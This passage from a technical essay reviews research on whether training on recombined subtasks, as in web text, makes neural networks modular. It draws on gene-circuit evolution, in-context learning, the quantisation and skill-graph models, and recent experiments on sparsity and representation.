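The bias θ corresponds to the latent task, and μ gives the probability of each bias.

Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs, such as a patient's symptom $x_n$ and a doctor's diagnosis $y_n$ at the same hospital. They add the condition that, once we know a patient's own symptom, another patient's symptom doesn't help predict her diagnosis. There must then be two independent latent quantities, θ for how common the symptoms are and ψ for how the doctors diagnose them:

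$$P(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_N,y_N)=\int\!\!\int\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid x_n,\psi)\,p(x_n\mid\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)\,d\nu(\psi)$$

Independent data on two variables generally cannot show whether x causes y or y causes x without further assumptions. With exchangeable data, the two directions imply different patterns of independence between the pairs. Guo and colleagues tested this by simulating between 100 and 4,000 environments with different values of θ and ψ and taking only two pairs from each. With enough environments, the method found the right direction every time. By analogy, even very short documents could reveal separate mechanisms, as long as there are many documents and the items in each one stay together.

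The formula also has a consequence for prediction. Once the predictor has seen some pairs, the probabilities of θ and ψ still separate:

$$p(\theta,\psi\mid\text{pairs})\;\propto\;\Big[\mu(\theta)\prod_n p(x_n\mid\theta)\Big]\Big[\nu(\psi)\prod_n p(y_n\mid x_n,\psi)\Big]$$

An ideal predictor can therefore update its estimate of θ without using its estimate of ψ. If each has ten possible values, two separate estimates take 20 numbers, while a table of all the combinations takes 100. With six such quantities, separate estimates take 60 numbers and the table takes a million. A network of limited size can save space by exploiting this independence. That is a stronger reason than task variation alone to expect different parts of the network to handle different quantities to some degree, although a network could still mix the 60 numbers across all its units.

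Text meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. The order of sentences usually matters, and the result on causal direction assumes no hidden common causes. Guo and colleagues also found the direction with statistical tests, so their experiments don't show whether gradient descent would separate the mechanisms.

### How many tasks does a network need?

*Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Allan Raventós and colleagues, 2023) measured how the number of training tasks affects what a transformer learns. Each task was a list w of eight numbers. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output equal to w·x plus noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The set of tasks was drawn before training and reused throughout, and its size ranged from one task to about a million.

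They compared the transformer with two ideal strategies. One weights every task in the training set by how well it fits the examples so far, as in the formula for latent tasks. The other is ridge regression, which fits the examples with a mild penalty on large coefficients and also works for tasks outside the set. With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first strategy and did badly on new tasks. Beyond a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000 training tasks, it behaved like ridge regression and could solve new ones.

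This made the transformer a slightly worse predictor of its training data, because the optimal strategy for that data uses knowledge of the set of training tasks. Networks are therefore not always the exact Bayesian predictors that the theory describes. Yue Lu and colleagues later derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024). In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Liam Carroll and colleagues report that, with intermediate numbers of tasks, a transformer can first behave like ridge regression and later specialise in its training tasks. The threshold therefore depends partly on how long training lasts.

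These results resemble what the AI Safety Camp team hoped to achieve with goals that never repeat. With enough different tasks, the network stops relying on the ones it has seen and learns a more general solution. But the tasks all required the same procedure with different numbers, not different combinations of subtasks. The general solution might even have fewer separate parts than a memorised collection, because one procedure serves every task.

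### The weights stay and the activations change

In the evolution experiments, changing the goal led to changes in the circuits' wiring. *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues, 2017) points out that each of those circuits could perform only one function until a mutation altered its structure. A language model's weights stay the same when the task in the context window changes, so training favours a single network that detects the task and responds accordingly. That network might route the text through separate parts for different subtasks or use the same tangled units in a different way each time.

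Jiménez and colleagues searched for small circuits that do this in simulated tissue. Each cell in a row had two genes that could affect each other, but only one could affect neighbouring cells. The two possible functions were spreading one state from cell to cell and making neighbouring cells adopt opposite states. The team tried all 1,200 possible wirings with ten million sets of parameters each, and found 258 that could perform both functions with suitable parameters. In 72 wirings, a context signal could switch the function by raising the background activity of one gene, without changing the interactions between the genes.

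Some of these circuits combined two simpler ones, each responsible for one function. But in others, which Jiménez and colleagues call "emergent", one function needed the whole circuit. These were as robust as the combined ones. A network with only two genes per cell has no room for separate modules, and an exhaustive search doesn't show which designs evolution or gradient descent would find. Still, the emergent circuits show that behaviour can depend on context without a separate part for each behaviour.

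### One genotype, several patterns

A reader of the AI Safety Camp team's work suggested a better biological parallel in 2022. The reader imagined a soil microbe that lives for about a week, so some generations are born in winter and others in summer. Its genome could evolve a "season sensor" that triggers the right behaviour. The team's experiment with alternating goals had no such sensor, and the reader did not strongly expect it to produce modules. Another commenter mentioned cyanobacteria, which have a daily clock even though their life cycle can be as short as six to twelve hours.

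A member of the team replied that experiments on specialised genes had covered much the same situation. In those experiments, a network has already adapted to both goals, and its starting conditions determine which behaviour it produces. The team saw little difference between this and varying goals, but the difference is crucial for language models because a pretrained model resembles the microbe with the sensor.

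In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner evolved networks of ten genes. Each gene is either active or inactive and can activate or repress others. The genes update repeatedly until they settle into a stable pattern, which is the network's output. For the first 500 generations, selection in each of 200 populations favoured networks that produced pattern I. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that produced both pattern I and a new pattern II, each from different starting states. Half of the genes had the same activity in both patterns.

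Modularity rose in most populations after the second pattern became part of the goal. In one example, the normalised modularity score rose from −0.1 to 0.7, where 0 means no more modular than chance. The genes with the same activity in both patterns formed one module, and the genes whose activity differed formed another. The increase lasted for at least 10,000 further generations. It didn't occur when selection favoured only pattern I. Adding a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups raised modularity again.

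Espinosa-Soto and Wagner also tested whether such networks were easier to adapt. After the populations had evolved three patterns, they evolved a fourth much faster if it combined the states of existing modules in a new way than if it was random. This happened even though selection had never made the networks alternate between goals.

Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, repeated the main experiment with 500 populations, of which 475 adapted. The average score for the expected division into two modules rose from 0.14 standard deviations below the random average to 2.57 above it. Modularity also rose in densely connected networks, but by less. When selection favoured a single pattern, making connections scarcer didn't raise modularity, so in these networks the need to produce two patterns mattered more than the number of connections.

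In another set of runs, selection favoured both patterns from the first generation. After 10,000 generations, the average score was already 2.17. This result is the most relevant to pretraining because the goal never changed. Fitness was the product of the scores for the two patterns. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the goal had the same form as a mixture loss with equal weights. A fixed goal can therefore produce modules if one network has to behave differently under different conditions.

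A simple case shows why. Write 1 for an active gene and −1 for an inactive one, and let a gene become active if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. In pattern I, all the genes are active. In pattern II, the genes in set A stay active and those in set B are inactive. For any one gene, let a be the total weight of its connections from set A, and b the total from set B. To remain in both patterns, the network needs

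$$\text{for a gene in A:}\quad a+b>0\ \text{ and }\ a-b>0,\quad\text{so } a>|b|$$

$$\text{for a gene in B:}\quad a+b>0\ \text{ and }\ a-b<0,\quad\text{so } b>|a|$$

Each gene must depend more on its own set than on the other set. These conditions allow some connections between the sets, but strong connections make mistakes more likely. Espinosa-Soto found that modularity rose further when random disturbances changed the starting states more often, probably because more of the harmful connections then showed their effects.

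But this derivation works only because every gene is part of the required output. A transformer's loss depends only on its final predictions, so its hidden units can take any values that produce the right predictions. In this respect, the gene network is like the linear model with a single matrix, where the task determined the connections, and a transformer is more like the two-layer network, where the task left them open. The cue was also unusually direct. Each starting state was the required pattern with at most a few genes changed, so the network only had to correct those genes, whereas a language model may have to infer its task from text that looks nothing like the continuation.

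The increase in modularity also depended on the patterns partly overlapping. Modularity didn't increase when every gene had to change between pattern I and pattern II, even though the networks evolved to produce both. In the simple case, reversing every gene's state reverses the sign of every sum, so a network that can maintain pattern I can automatically maintain its opposite, and requiring both adds no new demand. The pressure towards modules came from having to keep some genes constant while others changed. For text to exert a similar pressure, its tasks would have to share some computations and differ in others.

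## Is web text made of subtasks that recur in new combinations?

It is easy to find computations that very different texts could share. Here is a short passage, made up as an example:

> The recipes in Nadia's book serve four. Nadia had invited twelve people, so she tripled the flour from 200 g to 600 g.

A network could predict several of these words with subtasks that are useful elsewhere:

| Word | Subtask | Where else it occurs |
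|---|---|---|
| serve | Making the verb agree with "recipes", although "book" is nearer | "The terms of the lease apply" |
| Nadia (second mention) | Copying a name from earlier in the text | Characters in a novel, variables in a program |
| she | Linking a pronoun to a person | Biographies, match reports |
| tripled | Dividing 12 by 4 | Drug doses, map scales |
| 600 | Multiplying 200 by 3 | Invoices, physics problems |
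| g (last word) | Keeping to the same unit | Laboratory protocols |

If Nadia had halved the flour, the last number would be 100, but the name, pronoun and unit would stay the same. Similarly, the XORs stayed the same when the circuits' goal switched from AND to OR. A lease needs the table's agreement and name-copying subtasks but little arithmetic, while an invoice needs a lot of arithmetic and hardly any grammar.

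But a network might also predict the number without multiplying, if it had seen enough articles in which something tripled from 200 to 600. The comparison with MVG holds only if subtasks recur, texts combine them in different ways, and there are too many combinations to learn one by one.

### The quantisation model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that language modelling as a whole divides into discrete pieces of knowledge or skill. They call these pieces quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. Some quanta are useful more often than others. If k is a quantum's rank in order of usefulness, the model assumes that the share of tokens that need it is

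$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive number and ζ(α + 1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each token needs one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the n most useful quanta then has an average loss of about

$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

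If every quantum uses the same number of weights, n is proportional to network size. The loss above the minimum a then falls as a power of network size, which is roughly what researchers observe in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, halving the loss above a would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

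With the same α, the formula implies that the thousand most useful quanta would be useful for only about 46 per cent of tokens, and the million most useful for about 70 per cent. But even the millionth would be useful once in every 40 million tokens, or about 7,500 times in the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training data. If the power law extends that far, rare skills would recur often enough to learn.

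Subtasks can recur without being combined in new ways, though. Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks, each of which was to find whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Extra input bits indicated which subtask to do, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, while their average loss fell smoothly as a power of network size and of training time. But each example used exactly one subtask, so such smooth scaling can arise without any combination of subtasks.

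### Looking for the skills in a real model

To find quanta in a language model, Michaud and colleagues compared gradients. If the model uses the same part to predict two tokens, the weights in that part should affect both losses in a similar way. For each token i they computed the gradient $g_i$ of its loss, and for each pair of tokens the cosine similarity

$$c_{ij}=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

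An algorithm then sorted 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly into 400 clusters with similar gradients. Many of the clusters made sense. One consisted of places where the model continued a numbered sequence, although the numbers differed. In most clusters, however, the model predicted the same token every time, usually for a recognisable reason.

Cluster size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24. The model predicted −1.08, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values agree, but almost any nearby value would have agreed too. The method also assigns each token to a single cluster, as if one skill were enough to predict it. But the researchers also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several network sizes, which they interpret as a sign that most tokens need several quanta. That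 would support recombination, though they acknowledge that learning might simply be gradual, with no discrete skills underneath.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) offers some support for the first interpretation. Grouping tokens by how their loss changed during training revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns that are several tokens long. A second method, which divided each change in loss among different directions of movement in the weights, found a similar skill and several others. Some of these improved suddenly while the loss on the tokens themselves fell smoothly. However, the list of skills depends on the method. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta researchers discover often don't correspond to any skill a person would recognise, and that the quantisation model leaves out how skills depend on one another. Liu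 and colleagues report that this model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of more training steps.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extended the model to skills that build on other skills. In one experiment, a network learned 32 tasks, each of which combined its own subtask z with a subtask s shared by all 32. The answer to each task was z NAND s. A network that has learned only z can get the answer right whenever z is 0, but can do no better than chance when z is 1, so its average loss should be half a bit. One task's loss levelled off near that value, then fell almost to zero when the network learned s.

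Another experiment by Minniti and colleagues gives less support to the comparison with MVG. They again built some tasks on others, and varied only how often each kind appeared. When the composite tasks were about as common as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first, as expected if it reused them. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently without building on the simpler ones. So a subtask can recur throughout the data without becoming a shared computation in the network, although this conclusion rests on the order of learning and the shape of the loss curves, not on an inspection of the network's parts.

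### The skill graph

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use a graph that connects each piece of text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. Each piece is between a paragraph and a few pages long and requires several skills (k). The central assumption is that these k skills are independent random draws from one large set.

They defend this assumption with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To see that "they" means the councilmen, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about demonstrations. Other ambiguous pronouns occur in different situations, so the skills needed alongside pronoun resolution vary widely from text to text.

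If the assumption is right, the number of combinations soon exceeds the size of any corpus. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common skills, each text uses eight of them, and the corpus contains 12 billion texts, which is about how many 500-token pieces Olmo 3's main mixture would make.

| Skills in the combination | Possible combinations | Average occurrences of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 million | 6,700 |
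| 3 | 170 billion | 4 |
| 4 | 420 trillion | 0.002 |

Nearly every pair would occur, but at least 99.8 per cent of the combinations of four would not. The result doesn't depend much on the number of skills. With a thousand skills instead of 10,000, most combinations of five would be missing. A model that can handle even a tenth of such combinations must therefore have learned something more general than the combinations it was trained on.

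Arora and Goyal also give a reason to expect that it will. Suppose a model makes mistakes on a tenth of all texts and each text uses eight skills. The lines in the graph are random, so a set of texts this small can't contain most of the lines for many skills. Their theorem implies that, for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most about 31 per cent of the texts that use the skill.

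To extend this to pairs of skills, they join the texts in pairs and treat each pair of skills as one new skill. A joined text is about twice as likely to contain a mistake, so the same guarantee holds for pairs once the loss above the minimum has halved. According to the scaling law they use, halving it takes roughly ten times as many weights and ten times as much data.

The two skills in a pair may come from different halves of a joined text, so the theorem doesn't show that the model can apply both to the same problem. It also can't be evidence that text recombines its subtasks, because Arora and Goyal assume random combination from the start. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a stricter graph, in which a model can combine two skills only if it has learned their prerequisites and the skills have occurred together often enough. More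 advanced skills must occur together more often. Under these conditions, the model would still be unable to make many of the missing combinations.

### Can models combine skills they learned separately?

*Skill-Mix* (2023) turned the skill graph into a test in which a language model must write a short text that illustrates several named skills at once. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) used this test on a three-billion-weight version of Llama that was poor at two forms of reasoning, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. For each skill, the researchers trained a set of special input tokens on 300 examples. Some examples also called for one or two other skills, but none combined the two target skills. When the prompt included both sets of tokens, the model showed both skills with high accuracy on 50 new queries.

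*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), by contrast, found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 100 per cent on every skill separately, but its median score on pairs of skills was 0 per cent, and no pair reached 10 per cent. Training the skills to work despite irrelevant text in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

The results may differ because many of the Llama examples already combined the new skill with others, while the Qwen model learned each skill without any combined examples. If so, it matters a lot whether text recombines its subtasks, since networks may not learn to combine skills they were only trained on separately. But the tasks also differed, and both experiments added skills to a model that had already finished pretraining.

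### How freely do topics and formats combine?

The best direct measurement of recombination in web text concerns whole documents. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics, such as health or history, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. A large language model labelled a sample of the pages, and small classifiers trained on its labels sorted the rest.

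To see whether the topic of a page determines its format, they computed the normalised mutual information,

$$\text{NMI}(T;F)=\frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}$$

where H(T) and H(F) measure how varied the topics and formats are, and I(T;F) measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Web text scored about 0.10. Most of the 576 pairs occurred about as often as independence would predict, with understandable exceptions such as documentation and software development.

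Topic and format also seem to matter separately in training. Wettig and colleagues searched separately for better proportions of topics and of formats, multiplied the two sets of proportions together, and trained a billion-parameter model on the resulting mix. It averaged 54.6 on nine tests, compared with 51.6 for the original proportions, 53.7 for adjusting only topics, and 53.4 for adjusting only formats.

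This is good evidence that text recombines at a coarse level. Web text includes plenty of gardening tutorials, but also gardening forums and tutorials about tax. It is weaker evidence about subtasks, because a topic is not a computation, and Wettig and colleagues designed their two sets of categories to be complementary. When they instead divided the pages with a standard clustering algorithm, the clusters had an NMI of 0.46 with topic and only 0.13 with format. Even with 576 clusters, the algorithm mostly failed to separate formats.

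### Patterns that recur within a document

Subtasks also recur within a single document. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, call two phrases in the same context window a parallel structure if they follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they took a small language model with weights w and trained it for one step on the last word of the earlier phrase, which gave it new weights w′. If $x$ is the last word of the later phrase and c is the text just before it, the strength of the pair is

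$$\log p(x\mid c;w')-\log p(x\mid c;w)$$

A high value means that practice on the first phrase helped the model predict the second. In the pairs they found, the two phrases were 343 tokens apart on average. Some pairs were exact repeats, while others shared only a grammatical construction or a type of fact, such as a basketball player's name followed by his position.

They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with between 117 million and 1.6 billion weights, on text in which they had replaced the last word of each later phrase with a random one. They trained other models on text with the same number of random words in other places. They then tested whether all the models could learn nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying a phrase, from examples in the prompt.

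| Words replaced | Fall in accuracy relative to clean text |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1.5% |
| Depending on distant text, but not in parallel structures | 17.5% |
| In parallel structures other than repeats | 37.9% |
| In all parallel structures | 51.1% |

When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples, the models learned the tasks about as well as those trained on randomly corrupted text. They had mostly lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. Copying fell by 81.8 per cent even when exact repeats were left intact, so learning from one kind of parallel structure seems to help with others. The method exaggerates the effect to some degree, because inserting a random word removes a pattern and also trains the model not to rely on it. Chen and colleagues also used models that had already been trained on clean text. Still, the experiment shows that recurrence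 in real text affects what a network learns, which a list of plausible subtasks could not show.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied two further properties of text under more controlled conditions. Words are bursty, meaning a rare word tends to occur several times in one document and then not again for a long time. Word frequencies are also highly skewed, with a few very common words and many rare ones.

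The experiments used handwritten characters from about 1,600 classes instead of words. A transformer received eight labelled images, followed by a ninth that it had to label. In bursty sequences, three of the eight images belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could get the answer from the context. In the other sequences, the images were random, and the network generally had to rely on a memorised label. Raising the share of bursty sequences or increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 led to more in-context learning and less memorising.

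When all the classes were equally common, Chan and colleagues found no network that was good at both memorising classes and using the context. A network could do both when a class's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by its rank, which is close to the skew of many natural languages. It memorised the most common classes and used the context for the others. In a set of 1,600 classes with that skew, the ten most common would make up about 37 per cent of the images.

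If combinations of subtasks are similarly skewed, a small number of common ones might make up much of the text, while most possible ones are rare or missing. A network could then memorise the common ones and learn a general method only for the rest, which would complicate the argument that there are too many combinations to memorise. This extrapolates from images to text and from single items to combinations, but the count of missing combinations can't rule out such a skew.

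### Does adding code help?

Recombination is easier to see in computer code than in most prose, since the same variables and functions appear in many different arrangements. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) tested whether more code makes a model better at handling new combinations in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models with 374 million weights on mixtures of English web text and code. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0 to 90 per cent. In the other, they kept the amount of English at 132 billion tokens and added code, up to half of the total. They ran each condition five times.

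They then trained the models briefly to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The test sentences combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. For example, phrases like "on the mat" were attached only to the object of a sentence in training, but to the subject in the test. In a version of the task with simpler formulas, accuracy on such structures rose with the share of code. The fitted slopes were 0.147 with a fixed total and 0.165 with added code, or gains of about 13 and 8 percentage points over the ranges tested.

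Petty and colleagues found that adding code hardly changed the share of outputs with balanced parentheses, so by this simple measure, code had not merely taught the models to write tidier formulas. But with the original, more complicated formulas, accuracy on new structures stayed near zero whatever the mixture. On turning active English sentences into passive ones, more code made the models worse at new combinations, even when the amount of English stayed the same.

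The composition of the training data therefore affects how well a network recombines what it has learned, but the benefit of code didn't carry over from formulas to English. If code had produced a general module for combining elements, one would expect at least some benefit in both. The skill may instead be tied to the look of code.

### Subtasks that always occur together

Such bundles are a serious problem for the comparison with MVG. Suppose that a network has to predict both the spelling and the currency in the rest of a document. Let s be 1 if the earlier text uses British spelling and −1 if it uses American spelling, and let m be 1 if the earlier prices are in pounds and −1 if they are in dollars. Most writers are consistent, so the correct outputs are simply s and m. A separated solution predicts each from its own input. An entangled solution uses the average of s and m for both:

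| Earlier text | s, m | Correct outputs | Separated | Entangled | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling, pounds | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| American spelling, dollars | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | Yes |
| British spelling, dollars | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | No |
| American spelling, pounds | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | No |

If the data contain only the first two rows, both solutions fit them perfectly and have the same loss. A small penalty on the squared weights would favour the entangled solution, for the same reason as in the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues.

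The web does contain examples of the other two rows. An Australian shop uses British spelling and dollars, and an American may give the price of a London hotel in pounds. As in the linear model, such exceptions needn't be common to favour the separated solution. Subtasks that occur together on most websites will usually occur separately on some, but for rarer subtasks these exceptions may be too few to have this effect.

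Bundles also reduce the number of combinations. If the 10,000 skills in the earlier calculation came in fixed groups of four, each text with eight skills would contain two groups. There would be only about three million possible pairs, each occurring nearly 4,000 times, and a network could learn them one by one. Real skills lie somewhere between fully independent and fixed in groups, but nobody seems to have measured where.

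One reason is that there is no agreed list of subtasks. Kashtan and Alon knew the exact parts of their goals because they had built the goals out of XORs. For text, it is unclear even whether predicting the "600" in Nadia's recipe takes one subtask (scaling a recipe) or three (finding the quantity, reading "tripled" as a factor and multiplying). Many judgements, such as whether a sentence sounds sarcastic, may draw on many abilities at once and have no clear boundary. The neat divisions in this field usually come from the researchers' own categories or from the settings of a clustering algorithm, so they are weak evidence that the text itself is divided the same way.

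Recurrence is the best supported of the three requirements, because it holds under any reasonable list of subtasks and disrupting it changes what models learn. Recombination is well established for topics and formats, but only plausible for the finer subtasks that might become modules. There are almost certainly too many possible combinations to memorise, although the common ones may be few enough for a network to learn separately. Web text probably comes closer to modular variation than anything an experimenter has designed by hand, but it divides into subtasks much less cleanly than the goals in the 2005 study.

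## Do networks trained on recombined tasks by gradient descent become modular?

Researchers don't have a list of the true subtasks of web text, so they can't check whether a language model's parts match them. In smaller experiments, they choose the subtasks themselves, train a network and look for matching parts. Most of these experiments mix all their tasks under one fixed loss, as pretraining does, so they can show whether recombined subtasks produce modules without switching between goals during training.

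### Which combinations reveal the parts?

In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug and colleagues (2024) studied a student network that learns from a teacher that combines known modules differently for each task. The student receives only examples of the teacher's behaviour. They proved that, under certain conditions on the training tasks, the student can recover the modules "up to linear transformation" without learning exponentially many combinations.

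A few combinations can be enough to identify the modules. Suppose the modules are two matrices, A and B, and each task adds them in some proportion. A student trained only on A + B cannot separate A from B. If it also learns A + 2B, subtracting the first task from the second gives B, and subtracting B from the first task gives A. Similarly, 20 modules need only 20 suitable combinations, although there are more than a million ways to choose which of the 20 to include.

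The linear transformation is an important limit, however, because it allows a network to generalise to every new combination of subtasks without having a part for each subtask. For example, the student could store the matrices P = A + B and Q = A − B instead of A and B. It would then produce A + 2B as 1.5P − 0.5Q, and could produce any other combination equally well. But removing P would damage almost every task, including A alone and B alone.

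Nonlinear networks may also need to be trained on the modules together. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Module A adds x to the first unit's input and y to the second's. Module B adds −x to the first unit's input. When the modules are combined, x cancels, and the network outputs y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. A student trained only on B alone might put the −x on the second unit instead, since this doesn't change B's output. If this student then combines B with A, it outputs 1 instead of 0 for x = 1 and y = 0.

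These examples suggest that, in text, each subtask should occur in several different combinations, and no group of subtasks should always occur separately from the rest. Web text probably meets the second condition easily, since verb agreement and the copying of names occur alongside almost everything else. Subtasks that always occur together, such as spelling and currency on most websites, are a bigger problem because a network trained on them is like a student that only practises A + B.

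But Schug and colleagues studied when *modular* systems discover the structure of their tasks. Their student network was already designed to combine modules, unlike an ordinary transformer. They also used meta-learning, which trains a network across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to each. The theorem therefore shows that a limited set of combinations can contain enough information to identify the modules, but not that pretraining would make a language model divide into such modules.

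### When is it cheaper to keep variables apart?

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out whether a network uses less energy when it mixes its variables or keeps them apart. The network's hidden units must encode several variables so that a linear readout can recover each one exactly, and their activity, like a neuron's firing rate, can't be negative. The best code minimizes the sum of the average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. They count a code as modular if each hidden unit depends on at most one variable.

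Suppose two uncorrelated variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A unit that encodes only one of them needs a constant of 1 added to its input to keep its output from going negative. Two such units, one for each variable, add 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. A mixed unit that encodes $s_1+s_2$ needs a constant large enough to offset the lowest value of the sum. If both variables can be −1 at once, that constant is 2 and adds 4 to the energy, so separate units use less. If the sum never falls below −1.2, the constant is 1.2 and adds only 1.44, so the mixed unit uses less. The other energy terms cancel in this simple case.

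The full theorem also covers correlated variables. For two variables, measured from their averages and with signs chosen so that neither extends further below zero than above it, the best code is modular if

$$\big(\min(w_1s_1+w_2s_2)\big)^2+2w_1w_2\langle s_1s_2\rangle>(w_1\min s_1)^2+(w_2\min s_2)^2$$

for every pair of nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The angle brackets stand for an average over the data.

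We can apply this condition to the earlier example of spelling and currency, with 1 for British spelling or pounds and −1 for American spelling or dollars. If only the two usual combinations occur, the weights 1 and −1 give −2 on the left and 2 on the right, so the best code is mixed. If the two unusual combinations also occur, equally often and with a total share of p, the same weights give 2 + 4p on the left and still 2 on the right. The condition then holds for any p above zero, and other weights give the same result. But if only one unusual combination occurs, such as British spelling with dollars in a few texts, the best code is still mixed.

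The theorem's condition on a corpus is therefore weaker than independence. Two subtasks can occur together most of the time, as long as the extreme combinations of their variables also occur. But the theorem assumes that the network recovers every variable perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error in exchange for lower energy, very rare combinations did not affect the code. Rare goals also had a weak effect in the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues.

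Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. In one task, the network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When the two answers were independent, separate hidden units encoded them. Removing the extreme combinations from the data made units encode a mix of both answers, while removing the diagonal of the table of combinations did not. Correlating the answers without excluding any combination had less effect than removing the extreme combinations.

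Another experiment varied the training mixture. A recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next, had to track its position in a room and its displacement from a reward. The reward was in one of two fixed places in some rooms and at random places in others. The best code represented the two variables separately as long as some rooms had random rewards, even if most did not.

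But the data had this effect only because training penalized the networks' energy use and kept their activity nonnegative. Without these constraints, the bright-pixel network mixed the two answers even when they were independent. Dorrell and colleagues note that similar constraints are common in machine learning. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, keep activity nonnegative, and weight decay penalizes large weights. In their theorem, though, only the penalty on activity drives modularity, and standard pretraining has no such penalty. The theorem also assumes more hidden units than variables, but a language model may need to track too many features of its text for this to hold.

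### Five rules under one fixed loss

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network on five related rules at once. Each input was a pair of seven-bit numbers, a and b, and for every input the network had to output seven bits for each of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The last rule recombines operations from the others. The network had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and about 195,000 weights, and its architecture did not assign hidden units to particular rules. The loss was the average squared error on the five rules plus a penalty on the weights, and it stayed the same throughout training.

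To find out what each weight did, Shi and colleagues set it to zero and measured how much the output for each rule changed. They then selected the most important quarter of the weights in each layer, separately for each rule. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, counting only the rules that selected it, the weight's specialisation is

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

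The score M for a layer is the average of z over its selected weights, with more important weights counting for more. Some examples show what the numbers mean:

| How a weight's importance divides among the five rules | z |
|---|---|
| All for one rule | 1 |
| 95% for one rule, the rest shared equally | 0.88 |
| Equally between two rules | 0.38 |
| Equally among three rules | 0.17 |
| Equally among all five | 0 |

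With no penalty, the median M over 30 runs was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, raised M in the third layer to 0.481 at a strength of 1 and to 0.883 at a strength of 5. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise it further. M rose less in the second layer, and the weights leading into the first remained fairly unspecialised. The early part of the network was apparently shared between several rules, while the later part used different weights for different rules.

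M doesn't subtract the score expected by chance, unlike the normalised score for the 2005 circuits. If all weights were equally important and the five selections were independent random quarters, M would be about 0.51. The unpenalised network scored well below this, presumably because the weights that mattered most for one rule also tended to matter for others. The rise from 0.277 to 0.883 is therefore more informative than either number alone.

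Shi and colleagues also tested the weights selected for each rule on their own by setting all the other weights to zero. With the penalty at 5, this subnetwork was almost as accurate on its own rule as the whole network and worse on the other rules. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and kept less of their accuracy on their own rules. Accuracy is measured on individual bits, and guessing gets many of those right, so a subnetwork that can't compute a rule at all may appear to keep much of its accuracy.

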